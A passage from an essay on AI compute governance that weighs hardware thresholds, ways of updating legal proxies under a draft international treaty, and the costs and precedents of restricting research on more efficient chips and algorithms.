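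Memory thresholds are also useful against specialized chips. Training a model with 100 billion weights in the usual way takes at least 1.6 terabytes of memory, which is over the limit, and more efficient arithmetic does not reduce that amount. But a memory limit is not enough by itself, because a large cluster of Groq's chips could stay below it, given how little each chip holds (see the table). The definition of memory should also include every component that stores weights, or the owner of an analog chip could argue that its adjustable cells don't count.

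Transistor counts and manufacturing processes help foundries decide which orders to question, but they are poor measures of what a finished cluster can do. A fixed energy limit would allow more computation as chips became more efficient. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run of 10^26 operations would use about 97 gigawatt-hours on H100s but only 33 on chips three times as efficient. Energy use would work better as a reason for inspection. For instance, a law could require every computing site above 5 megawatts to declare its hardware.

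If the owner cooperated, a reference training task would be the most direct way to measure a chip's training ability. But an inference chip that scored zero could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning or run a dangerous model that someone else trained.

The most dependable rule would cover any cluster that exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit. It could also treat a cluster that uses an unfamiliar chip as covered until an independent laboratory has measured it. The owner, who knows the most about the design, would pay for the testing. The rule would need an exemption for small experiments so that university laboratories didn't have to pay to test every prototype.

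### When a legal measure stops tracking its purpose

All seven definitions are legal proxies, which stand in for something lawmakers care about but cannot measure directly. Training-run thresholds are also proxies, since they use the number of operations to stand in for what a model can do.

A proxy can stop measuring what it was meant to measure even if everyone obeys the law. For example, Nvidia's B300 is faster than the H100 at AI work but scores far lower on the older US measure of high-precision arithmetic. Proxies can also cover too much. The treaty's drafters admit that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers. Their draft lets officials exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even from the ban on large training runs.

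More efficient digital chips leave the link between operations and ability intact, but they let more developers reach a threshold, and in smaller buildings. Lowering the threshold would not help with that, so it would be more useful to improve monitoring of suppliers and of smaller clusters.

Lawmakers can plan for such changes by stating a rule's purpose in the law and letting officials update the technical details. The treaty draft leaves many definitions to annexes and provides for a review conference every three years. Three years is a long time in this field. If chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year, they will be about 4.5 times as efficient by the next conference. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, the operations needed will fall to 1/27 over the same period.

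The draft therefore lets its technical body test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 operations and propose new thresholds based on the results. Test results are a better basis for updates than a fixed schedule because they show directly whether the number of operations still predicts what a model can do. The same body could test new chips and publish their ratings in H100-equivalents.

Permanent changes are harder because the United States and China must both agree to them. Without that agreement, an emergency change lapses after 30 days, while a training run of the size in these examples takes 100 days. The need for both to agree stops either country from weakening the treaty on its own, but it also lets either one keep an outdated threshold that benefits it.

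Aarne and Petrie expect countries to renegotiate thresholds continuously, lowering them if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected and raising them if safeguards work well. Frequent changes would make planning harder, though, since a company that buys a cluster to use for five years needs some idea of which rules will apply to it. Advance notice and transition periods would help with routine changes but would defeat the purpose of an emergency one.

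### Restricting research on better chips

The most drastic way to keep a threshold working is to slow the technology that undermines it. Article VIII of the treaty draft would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, better ways of making them, and algorithms that greatly reduce the computing needed for training. Officials would classify such research as either controlled, meaning they monitor it, or prohibited. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

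Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. They argue that better algorithms will make AI more capable even if developers can't use more computing, and that better chips would make forbidden data centers easier to conceal. They cite precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

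Such a ban would be expensive. If chips would otherwise have become 1.65 times as efficient each year, then after a three-year halt users would need about 4.5 times as much electricity for the same work as they would have without it. The draft exempts research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, but designers can't easily limit efficiency gains to harmless uses, because a more efficient matrix multiplier is useful for medical images and language models alike.

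The treaty also risks overreach. The director of its technical body could also use the emergency power to change the boundaries of restricted research, so an engineer might start a project legally and find it restricted the following week. American courts have never settled whether the government can make privately produced information secret by default. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The drafters accept that governments could abuse some of the treaty's powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That is a reason to accept severe restrictions to prevent human extinction, but not a reason to accept them to enforce the reporting duties in European or Californian law.

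Restricting chip design alone would bring little benefit. Unless governments also stopped progress in algorithms, a ban on specialized training chips would only delay the gain from those chips by roughly a year, because better algorithms would deliver the same gain in that time. Such restrictions might also block some useful safety measures. A chip with a harmless model permanently fixed in its circuits can't train a new one, so a regulator could let people use it with much less supervision than a GPU.

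Governments could start with the draft's milder category and monitor chip research instead of prohibiting it. They could let designers build more efficient chips as long as the designers told inspectors how many operations each new chip performs per unit of energy. A secret developer would not report that figure, but inspectors could at least use data from similar commercial chips to estimate how much training a 4-megawatt building could do.
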